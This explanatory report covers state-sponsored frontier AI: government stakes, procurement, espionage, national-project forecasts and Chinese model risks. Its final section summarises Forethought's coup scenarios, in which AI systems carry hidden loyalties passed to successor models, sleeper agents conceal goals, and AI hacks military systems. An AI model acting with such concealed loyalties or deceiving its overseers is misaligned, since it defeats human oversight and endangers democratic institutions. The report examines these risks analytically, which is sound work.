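# State-sponsored frontier AI and what it changes in threat models

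## What a state programme is and what a threat model assumes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. Private companies build the best-known systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. Governments invest in these companies, buy their models, sometimes delay a release, and worry about spies from other governments. A state programme is an effort to develop or obtain frontier AI that a government owns, pays for, directs or compels.

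Such programmes matter for safety because many accounts of how AI could cause harm are about a criminal or terrorist who gets help from a chatbot that a company runs and can switch off. A government with its own copy of the model does not depend on a company for access.

### Five ways to sponsor frontier AI

The most literal way for a state to sponsor AI is to run the laboratory itself. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have built a prototype of a shared language model called Chandler after a year of work, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). Each site trains the model without sending its raw data to the others. The project's lead, Siva Rajamanickam, told Sandia Lab News that commercial models "often fall short" on questions about the laboratories' work because they don't have access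 to the data they would need. Chandler is a pilot for specialist queries, not a frontier model, but the government owns the whole project.

A government can also put money or computing power into a company it does not run. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* reports that Canada will invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto developer, in stages and through a state-owned corporation. The responsible minister said the deal gives Canadians "a seat at the table". A stake does not by itself show how much say a government has. For example, state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's nearly $16 billion funding round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, but their participation does not establish who directs the research.

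Armed forces and intelligence services may prefer to buy a company's model and have it adapted to secure networks. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that Anthropic put its Claude models into classified US government environments on the condition that they not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly pushed back against these conditions in early 2026. A government can therefore buy a model without settling whether it or the company decides what the model may do.

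A state can control how a model is used and released without owning it. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed someone had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic maintained the problem was limited. The Cairo Review places formal seizure of a company at the far end of a continuum, and puts restrictions like this one, reporting duties and early government access to new models well short of it.

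A state can also take a model, or the secrets behind it, without the developer's consent. It might steal the files, plant an informant, or use distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) against the developer's rules. Public examples seldom include proof that a government was involved. The FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the arrest and called state-sponsored espionage a reality, but he did not say that a state was behind this case. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude 16 million queries through 24,000 fake accounts to copy its abilities, according to the aggregator gentic.news. The accusation does not show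 that Beijing directed the three companies.

### What goes into a model, and what a copy contains

Making a frontier model takes chips, electricity, data, researchers and algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, uses the most resources. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

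Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the price of an H100 at roughly $40,000. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost about $4 billion, though a developer can spread the cost over many models or rent the chips. The chips also need power and buildings, so a government can contribute by speeding up permits and grid connections, even if it never pays for a chip.

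Data comes largely from the internet, but states also hold data that no company can access, including data from nuclear laboratories. Skilled people are scarcer. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without being noticed.

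Algorithms are the methods of training, and better ones reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, an equally able one trained for the same length of time would need about 11,000 after two years at the low rate and fewer than 30 at the high rate.

An AI model is a network of simple processing units. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and training adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, because anyone who has a copy of them can run it.

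Model weights are a file, so they are much easier to copy than the physical and human inputs, such as data centres and research teams. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. He adds that training may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run the trained model. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids most of the expense. Ordinary training puts copies on many machines and saves earlier versions, which is one reason no developer can yet prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

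A copy does not come with the people who know how to build its successor, though, so it falls behind as the frontier advances. The UK AI Security Institute found, in work that Zhang cites, that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they are allowed to generate more text. Generating more text takes more computing capacity, so a holder with little capacity also gets less out of the same model than a holder with a lot.

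Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Most Chinese laboratories do so, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), and by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models alone had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. After a download, the original developer cannot update the filters, cut off the user or see what the user does. A state can therefore obtain a copy as complete as a stolen one without having sponsored the model's development.

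### The fields of a threat model

A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause harm, with what means and by what route, and what might prevent it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of AI in cyber defence, calls for threat models to cover the feasibility and cost of misuse, the motives and capabilities of the actors, and concrete scenarios. Six fields cover most of this: the actor, its resources, its aim, its access to the model, the safeguards it faces, and who is watching.

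Writing the fields out helps avoid vague labels. Zhang surveyed twelve developers' published safety policies and found that several refer to "well-resourced" actors without defining the term. In his master's project at Tsinghua University, he divides resources into six scales: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. An actor can score high on some scales and low on others. His example is a radicalised microbiologist who works alone with less than $1,000 but has expertise and access to a university laboratory.

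Access also comes in degrees, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes. Anyone who can send a model prompts can try to trick it into answering requests it would normally refuse. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, requires at least a service that permits it. Some techniques work on the model's internal activity while it runs, and only the developer can use them on a closed model. Anyone who has the weights can use all of these methods.

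With the fields in place one can ask about uplift: how much an AI system raises an actor's chance, speed or scale of success over what the actor could do without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the underlying relation as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do alone, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the AI system, and $X$ is the assisted user's access to outside resources, such as tools or information. The function $f_{\text{amp}}$ combines them into $C_{\text{user,eff}}$, what the user can do with help. Uplift is the difference between $C_{\text{user,eff}}$ and $C_{\text{user}}$. The formula gives no numbers, but it shows that uplift depends on both the user and the model, so the same model can give two users very different amounts of uplift.

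The table fills in the fields for two actors near opposite ends of the range. The sums and headcounts follow the lowest and highest steps of Zhang's scales.

| Field | Lone novice with a commercial chatbot | State service with its own copy of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person without training in the harmful field | An institution of a hundred people or more, with specialists and a memory that outlasts any of them |
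| Resources | Under $1,000, a home computer, public information | Over $10 million, its own laboratories and computing clusters, six months or longer |
| Aim | Often a single attack, or quick money | Continuing tasks such as espionage, sabotage or weapons work, usually in secret |
| Access | Prompts through the company's interface, which the company can withdraw | The weights, on its own machines, free to retrain |
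| Safeguards in the way | The model's refusals, filters on questions and answers, account checks | The service's own rules, and any refusals it has chosen to keep |
| Who is watching | The company, and perhaps the police | Internal inspectors, courts or legislators where they have access, and foreign intelligence services |

The differences in money and staff are ones of degree, even if vast, while those in the bottom half of the table are differences in kind. Nearly everything a company does to stop misuse after release depends on controlling the service, which lets it read logs, tighten filters and close accounts. It can do none of this against an actor with its own copy of the model.

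Uplift changes too, though it is hard to predict in which direction. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. The tasks tested knowledge and did not involve building anything. Specialists in a state service already know much of what those novices had to look up, so a model may add little to any one task. It could still let them attempt many more tasks, or finish sooner. Results from novices, whether alarming or reassuring, are therefore weak evidence of how much a model would help a state.

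Most sponsorship falls between the two columns. A service that buys a model may have to accept the vendor's terms, and a government with a stake in a company may have no better access than any other customer. A government that controls releases is one of the safeguards, at least against other actors.

### Misuse and loss of control

Both columns describe misuse, in which a person or an organisation pursues a harmful aim with AI assistance. Nothing has to go wrong inside the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the model may follow its user's instructions exactly. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it in a way they cannot stop or correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates the two. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it lists malicious use as one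 of its categories and places possible loss of control under malfunctions.

The distinction affects which remedies help. Making a model more obedient to its operator reduces the danger of loss of control but does nothing about an operator with harmful aims. It may even increase the danger from such an operator, because the methods that align a model with its controller's wishes work equally well for a bad controller, a problem that *Misalignment or misuse?* discusses. Both dangers can also arise in one programme. A service that trains away a model's refusals to use it for sabotage might find that the model also oversteps its orders.

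People disagree about what counts as misuse when a state is the one using AI. The US National Security Agency reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review. Washington would see this as ordinary intelligence work, but a threat model written in Beijing would list the NSA as a top adversary.

Most arguments about how to fill in that row come from two disagreements. The first is whether governments will build frontier AI themselves or invest in, buy from and regulate the companies that do. The second is whether the danger is a foreign rival or the government with power over the developers at home. Someone who fears the rival will want the model weights locked away and the country's own agencies well supplied with models, while someone who fears the government at home will see supplying those agencies as the problem.

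## Who will build the most advanced AI: governments or companies

People who expect governments to take over frontier AI often cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. A few physicists saw that a bomb was possible, officials were slow to listen, and the US government then built one in secret through the Manhattan Project. People who expect companies to stay ahead think of AI as a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy, which governments will buy and regulate but mostly leave to companies to develop.

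### The case for a government takeover

The best-known statement of the first view is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the book-length essay that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He writes about two future stages of AI: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do knowledge work at least as well as people do, and superintelligence, which would be much smarter than any human. His main claim is a prediction that the US government will end up in charge of building superintelligence, whether or not anyone likes the idea.

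Aschenbrenner's prediction starts with AI earning large technology companies over $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and AI agents beginning to automate software engineering and other office work widely by 2027 or 2028. As this happens, he argues, scientists, executives and officials will agree that superintelligence is close. A frightening event could make them agree sooner, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories.

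Aschenbrenner expects the US government then to react late and clumsily, but on a huge scale. He compares this to early 2020, when almost nobody took covid seriously and Congress, within weeks, appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Albert Einstein warned the President in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government's AI project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

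None of this requires the government to own the laboratories. He thinks it more likely that the laboratories would "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the state, and that the Pentagon would work with the venture much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He concedes that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since no US company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. He also wants more oversight than the Manhattan Project had, and suggests that the Senate confirm the venture's key officials.

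He considers security enough on its own to rule out companies building the most advanced AI by themselves. He thinks a private company probably cannot withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. Protecting the weights would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, limits on their freedom to leave, and physical defence of the data centres, and companies can't provide all of that without the state.

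He also worries that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in existence, a chief executive who controls it could overthrow the government. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, but he says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

Safety is part of the argument because companies in a race can't easily slow down, while a single project with a clear lead could use a few months of it to check whether its systems are under control. Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up in a year when the situation changes every week. He isn't confident that a government would handle it well either, but he is confident that the alternative is worse. Finally, he thinks only a state could defend the country against hostile uses of superintelligence and offer other countries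 a share of the benefits if they give up their own projects.

These are mostly reasons why a government *should* step in. Aschenbrenner predicts that it will because he assumes officials will agree with him once superintelligence looks near. His forecast therefore depends heavily on his timetable for AI progress, and Kannegieter (2024) objected that the timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Officials might also agree that all of these dangers are real and still choose a milder remedy than a merged national laboratory.

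### The proposal in Washington

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation to Congress. Despite the name, companies would build AGI under government contract. The Commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Secretary of Defense give a DX rating to goods the AI industry needs. DX is the highest priority the US government can give a defence order, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before their other orders.

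The Commission seems to have since dropped the idea of an AGI programme, at least in public. The USCC's *Recommendations* page lists ten key proposals for 2025. None of the public ones is an AGI programme, though they include a national goal of leading in quantum computing by 2030. One of the ten is classified and concerns competition with China in advanced technology, so the Commission may have continued the discussion there.

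The 2026 report came out on 18 November with 30 recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the AI recommendations would require independent security assessments before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models for certain sensitive purposes. They would also require exporters of advanced chips to certify that sales to China do not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary does not mention an AGI project.

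Concern in Congress has similarly moved away from which country reaches AGI first. A joint report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), also from November, finds that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price customers want, and its first recommendations come under the heading "Build the American Alternative". Its other findings concern how widely American firms use Chinese models, how much those models rely on abilities extracted from American ones, China's strategy of making other countries depend on its models, and the security risks.

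The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the government run several "moonshots" in parallel to improve the odds that one succeeds. Its memo to the President, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, argues that the country can support several because AGI does not depend on hardware alone. One project would put a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits come faster and agencies would have ready access. A general would lead it, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the US covid vaccine programme. SCSP also recommends a steering committee that would report to the President for six months, and an infrastructure bank to attract private capital.

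The SCSP does not say who would own the resulting systems. Under "The Nationalization Issue," it asks the government only to clarify which roles belong to the state and which to companies. That is a large gap in a plan for military clusters, though it may also be why the plan could appeal to people on both sides of the nationalization issue.

### How large an "AI Manhattan Project" could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates what such a project could buy. It assumes that the US government starts the project, pools private computing resources, and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today, and NASA's peak during Apollo at 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion.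 They use the higher figure and stress that they are neither recommending nor predicting such a project.

Their first estimate multiplies the money by what it buys. They measure a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it performs, and consider a run of 100 days after three years of purchases:

$$C \approx 0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2$$

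The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up the three years, assuming that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year. The next three terms are the annual budget in dollars, the operations per second that a dollar spent on H100 chips buys, and the number of seconds in 100 days. The 0.4 is the fraction of their maximum rate at which the chips do useful work, and the 2 accounts for a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic. The result is about $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP.

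The second estimate extrapolates Nvidia's sales of AI hardware to US customers and gives 27 million H100-equivalents and roughly $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. Berg and Ho settle on $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run up to the time of writing and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Berg and Ho conclude that chips would limit the project before power did. Running all those chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts, and large power plants have typically taken around five years to build. But they think a government could get enough power sooner. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it put its own orders first, to direct equipment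 and power to the project. They estimate that the generating capacity would cost about $8 billion, a small amount compared with the cost of the chips.

An earlier Epoch study had examined whether training runs could reach about $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of the decade. The national project would reach that scale by the end of 2027, moving the growth of computing forward by about two years. But the analysis of the national project also finds that pooling the country's chips alone would multiply the computing available to the largest project by four or five and gain about a year. A good part of the advantage would therefore come from combining chips that companies had bought or would have bought anyway.

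Berg and Ho list several limits to their estimate. It assumes money and political support. A war over Taiwan, which might itself prompt a national project, could cut off the supply of chips, and a buyer on this scale would push up prices. Developers also run many smaller experiments before a large training run, and those take time however many chips are available, so two years' more computing may give less than two years' more progress.

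### The case that companies will stay in front

Some people who want a large federal programme criticise the Manhattan analogy. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, a Lawfare article, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue for the Apollo programme as the model. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.

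Their first objection is that a secret military AGI project might damage public trust in AI and slow its adoption. Nuclear power, they write, has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but its adoption slowed dramatically because the public associated it with weapons and invisible radiation. They add that a secret project would concentrate power in a few hands. They also worry that a race to build power stations and data centres would favour China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and has been expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States.

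They also reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that gives decisive power to whoever has it first. Unlike a bomb, which has one use, AGI would have many, so they expect the advantage to go to the country that applies it most widely. They think trying to restrict the basic methods, which have been spreading since 2017, would probably fail and slow American progress. Their Apollo-style programme would be open and civilian, and would fund education, safety research, energy, shared data and approaches to AI that companies neglect.

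Aschenbrenner partly answers this. He expects a flourishing private market in civilian uses once the dangerous period has passed, and points out that Boeing built bombers for the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner. He also says that companies now keep their most important methods secret instead of publishing them. The two sides disagree mainly about the early period, and nobody has good evidence on how much a lead of a few months would be worth. If such a lead can decide a war, wide adoption comes too late to matter. Otherwise, a secret crash programme gives up a great deal for a small advantage.

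The analogy could also be self-fulfilling. The Cairo Review argues that laboratory leaders who compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons strengthen the case for state control, and that Beijing may take their remarks as signs of what Washington intends. It contrasts them with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who rejects the comparison because his chips are also used for video games and medical imaging. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in presenting chips as ordinary goods, but the argument about how Beijing may interpret such remarks doesn't depend on his view.

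The Cairo Review's own forecast is that control will grow by stages, which the table sets out for the United States.

| Degree of control | What the government gets | Who builds the model |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on incidents and large computing clusters, tests of new models | The company |
| Conditional permission | A say over some training runs, risky releases and who may use certain abilities | The company, within limits the state sets |
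| Operational integration | Classified development, priority access to chips and power, secure sites for selected models | The company, partly to the state's order |
| Formal nationalisation | Ownership or direct command | The state, with whichever staff stay |

It expects four kinds of event to push Washington up this scale. A model might cross a recognised danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology. Officials might learn too late about a major training run. The armed forces might come to depend on a few models and demand assured access to them. China might make a breakthrough. Aschenbrenner has much the same events in mind, but the Cairo Review expects them to produce something like the defence industry, in which firms stay private but accept security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

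Its reasons are practical. The laboratories are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products, and a takeover would raise questions about pay, liability, intellectual property, competition law and the constitution that no court could settle quickly. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn does mention "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, but the Cairo Review treats that as contingency planning.

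Beijing has far more power over private firms than Washington does, but the Cairo Review argues that this makes seizing laboratories less necessary, because officials can already steer companies through licences, procurement and access to computing. A nationalised laboratory could also fall behind, even with all the chips it needs, if its best engineers leave or its managers answer mainly to bureaucrats. An American project would face the same danger, and Aschenbrenner's plan to restrict researchers' freedom to leave would do little to attract new ones.

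His project closely resembles The Cairo Review's third stage. Both include private contractors, secure sites and a state with priority over supplies. They differ on whether several companies continue to build competing systems, and on who decides what those companies train and release.

### Does only a state have enough money?

The Manhattan Project needed public money because no company would develop an atomic bomb as a product. If frontier AI were also too expensive for private firms, governments would have to take over its development, regardless of their other reasons for doing so.

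A new Manhattan Project, at 0.4 per cent of US GDP, would cost roughly $100 billion a year, according to Chessen and Martell. (They give the same share for Apollo, but Berg and Ho give 0.8 per cent for NASA at its peak.) Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times after first-quarter results and reported by Tom's Hardware. That is about seven times the Manhattan-sized budget and nearly three times the $244 billion in Epoch's calculation. The company figure covers investment around the world, and some of it is unrelated to AI. Even if only half went to AI, the four companies would still be spending more than three times as much on it as a new Manhattan Project would.

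The US government does not currently have to pay for frontier AI development, because customers and investors already do. If it spent $100 billion on a separate project, it would be bidding for the same chips as companies with several times that amount to spend. Smaller countries are in an even weaker position, since 0.4 per cent of GDP in a $2 trillion economy is only $8 billion. Government funding could become necessary if investors lost confidence, or if a single cluster came to cost the trillion dollars that Aschenbrenner imagines.

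His other arguments don't depend on who has more money. Companies earn revenue by selling access to their models, so customers and competitors can see roughly what those models do. An intelligence service that wants an ability nobody else knows about can't get it from a public product, so it has a reason to commission or build something separate.

A rich company can hire more guards and better engineers, but it has no counterintelligence service and cannot defend a data centre against a military attack. A government can help without building the model itself, by protecting a private contractor's site and vetting its staff, as it does in the arms industry. Security is therefore a good reason for operational integration between the state and companies, but a weaker reason for a single national laboratory.

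Legal compulsion is harder to replace. Competing companies are unlikely to pool their chips in one project voluntarily, and competition law might stop them if they tried. A government can order suppliers to serve it first, and with new legislation it might force the companies to combine. Epoch calculated that pooling alone was worth about a year, so this power could matter more than any sum Congress is likely to appropriate. Private wealth also makes Aschenbrenner's worry about command more serious, because a company that can outspend the Manhattan Project is a stronger rival to an elected government.

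### What would favour each view

The period in which Aschenbrenner predicted a government project has only just begun, so the absence of a merged national laboratory in 2026 is weak evidence against his forecast. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission and the White House's Super Intelligence Force show that officials care about the subject, but neither has put the leading research teams under one command. His prediction of "some form" of government project is also vague enough that, read loosely, laboratories' existing Pentagon contracts would confirm it.

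A fairer test is who decides what to train and whether to release it. A government takeover would look more likely if the government moved researchers from rival companies to a shared secure site, ordered firms to pool their chips, or took over decisions about the next large training run. It would also look more likely if leading companies stopped releasing their best models while their data centres kept growing, though commercial caution could explain that too. Funding for a government computing cluster would be weaker evidence, because the state might use the cluster to run models that companies had trained.

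If separate companies kept paying for and training the best models while officials tested them, bought them and sometimes delayed a release, that would support the view that companies will build the most advanced AI. The strongest evidence would come from the US government's response to a crisis of the kind Aschenbrenner expects to trigger a government project, such as proof that China had stolen a leading model's weights. If the government tightened security rules and awarded more contracts but left the laboratories separate, that would cast doubt on his account of how governments react. His dates would also be in doubt if 2028 ended with no such project.

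Congress may provide some early evidence of a government takeover, since Aschenbrenner expects it to supply the money and some of the oversight. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Investigations would give the government more visibility, the lowest of The Cairo Review's degrees of control. A bill to merge the laboratories, or to fund a project that would merge them, would be a much clearer sign of a takeover.

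## Whom to fear: a rival state or the government in charge

People who fear a foreign rival mostly mean China. They worry that it will use advanced AI against the United States and its allies, or steal the best American systems. Those who fear the government in charge worry that whoever runs the leading programme, even an elected government, will use it to escape everyone else's control.

### China as the danger

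Daniel Remler worked on AI policy at the US State Department and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Red Lines* (2026), he argues that the greatest risks from Chinese models come from the political system behind them. The Chinese Communist Party tolerates no independent centres of power, and a 2017 law obliges every organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services. In his view, the state can therefore use any Chinese developer, whatever its owners want.

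He sorts the risks into three domains. In each, the Party can use AI directly, or it can benefit as other countries adopt Chinese models. He gives his verdicts in words rather than scores.

| Domain | Direct use by the Party | Effects of Chinese models spreading | Remler's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic (physical force, including cyberattacks) | Modernising the armed forces | Hostile states and groups download capable models with weak safeguards | Cyber: already useful for single stages of an attack, perhaps soon for whole campaigns. Conventional warfare: immature. Biology: concerning but uncertain |
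| Cognitive (what people believe and perceive) | Censorship, surveillance and influence campaigns | Access to foreign users' data, insecure software, answers that follow the Party line | Socially corrosive, hard to see or attribute, and worse over time |
| Economic-technological | Dominance in strategic industries | Foreign firms and ministries come to depend on Chinese models | Separate tasks automated so far; in the long run, American industry displaced |

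Cyberattacks are Remler's most urgent concern. On CyBench, a test of hacking skill, leading Chinese models could handle routine security work but needed human guidance for multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 could do some of a mid-level operator's work unaided, and Remler expected Chinese models to reach that level during 2026.

Remler is more cautious about biology. DeepSeek-R1 answered 38.6 per cent of the text questions in a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 per cent, but he accepts that this may matter little to a state with its own scientists. Missing safeguards worry him more. Between releases, Tencent's models went from refusing 98 per cent of one set of harmful biology questions to 6 per cent. Tencent was not the only developer whose refusal rates collapsed, and Remler says the rates recovered only after public tests exposed the problem.

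Remler's best evidence in the cognitive domain comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office. CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how far the answers repeated Party talking points. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3 per cent and an updated version released four months later scored 25.7 per cent, while OpenAI and Anthropic models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent. CAISI ran its own copies of the models, so the bias is in the weights and remains when a user runs the model at home. Remler concludes that Chinese models become more aligned with the Party as they improve, but he relies heavily on two versions of one model, and an Alibaba model in a later round scored only about 14 per cent.

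CAISI also found DeepSeek's agents to be 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Criminals or American spies could exploit this security flaw too, so its existence does not show that Beijing intended it. Beijing may still be able to exploit it first, because Chinese rules require firms to report such flaws to the authorities before publishing them.

Remler wants governments to judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous even if an American model could run a better one. Most of his evidence concerns commercial products that the Chinese state can use, so his case does not depend on the state building its own frontier system.

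He also complains that Western researchers focus on American models and so exaggerate the risks of technology that companies develop under the rule of law. People who fear the government in charge do not share his confidence that the law would hold.

### Whether China is already inside the laboratories

A rival state that can steal a frontier model does not have to build one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) claims that all of America's frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security. They spent a year investigating and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and people at the leading laboratories.

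The Harrises describe how the United States could lose a lead in AI. In their scenario, a US laboratory comes close to superintelligence, and Chinese intelligence notices and steals what it needs to reproduce the work. It then sabotages the laboratory in ways it can deny and gives the technology to Chinese companies to finish. The Harrises also argue that Beijing may already know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does, because US agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

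Anonymous insiders told the Harrises that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, but the public version of their study has long redactions. The public cases they cite involve a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, and a state-backed group that obtained a Microsoft key to data on its cloud servers. These cases show persistent attempts and some successes against large technology companies, but none shows the theft of a frontier model's weights.

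Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, tells a similar story in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. Security experts at major laboratories told him that China had probably got in already and could take whatever it really wanted. His account is second-hand and may come from the same small circle, so it adds less than an independent source would. Careful security officers also assume there is an intruder even when they haven't found one. The laboratories probably could not keep out a determined Chinese operation in April 2025, but it doesn't follow that China had already broken into all of them.

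The Harrises conclude that the United States needs a new, secure data centre and a programme tied from the start to offensive counterintelligence to disrupt similar projects abroad. They admit that this would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree, and they call for something like the nuclear chain of command so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked.

### How a leader could use AI to seize power

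*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what could happen if such checks failed. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check in three ways.

The simplest way for a head of state to seize power with AI is to replace the people who might refuse illegal orders. Suppose an army, afraid of falling behind a rival, buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. In some situations, the robots will carry out an illegal order. This can happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. Nor does a coup require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions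 when the rest of the forces stayed out.

Replacing officials in a civilian ministry with AI likewise removes people who might resign or talk to a journalist. It also makes existing powers more dangerous, because governments often lack the staff to use all their legal authority. Cheap AI labour would let a leader watch far more people or enforce laws selectively against opponents.

A leader could also rely on AI systems with a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI project might first replace the engineers with AI systems that obey only him, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor. Eventually the armed forces would buy and carefully test systems descended from these, but the systems might behave perfectly until he ordered them to do otherwise.

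Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that slipping a hidden loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because building these simple agents took a lot of human work and their deception was easy to discover. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over AI development, leaving fewer people who might notice.

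Finally, a small group could keep the strongest capabilities to itself. Its AI systems might hack the army's machines, design weapons in secret, or find legal and political ways to dismantle the constitution, which would not require military robots. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties easier to insert, since auditors with weaker AI would struggle to find them.

All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas like strategy, weapons development and hacking, which was well beyond what existed when Forethought wrote. Replacing soldiers with robots, and most routes that rely on hidden loyalty, also require governments or armed forces to deploy AI widely. Forethought invented its scenarios as illustrations and gives no probabilities for them.

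The historical premise is stronger. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, and Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Automation need not remove that protection, since a robot that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But it would be hard to specify which orders are illegal in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree.

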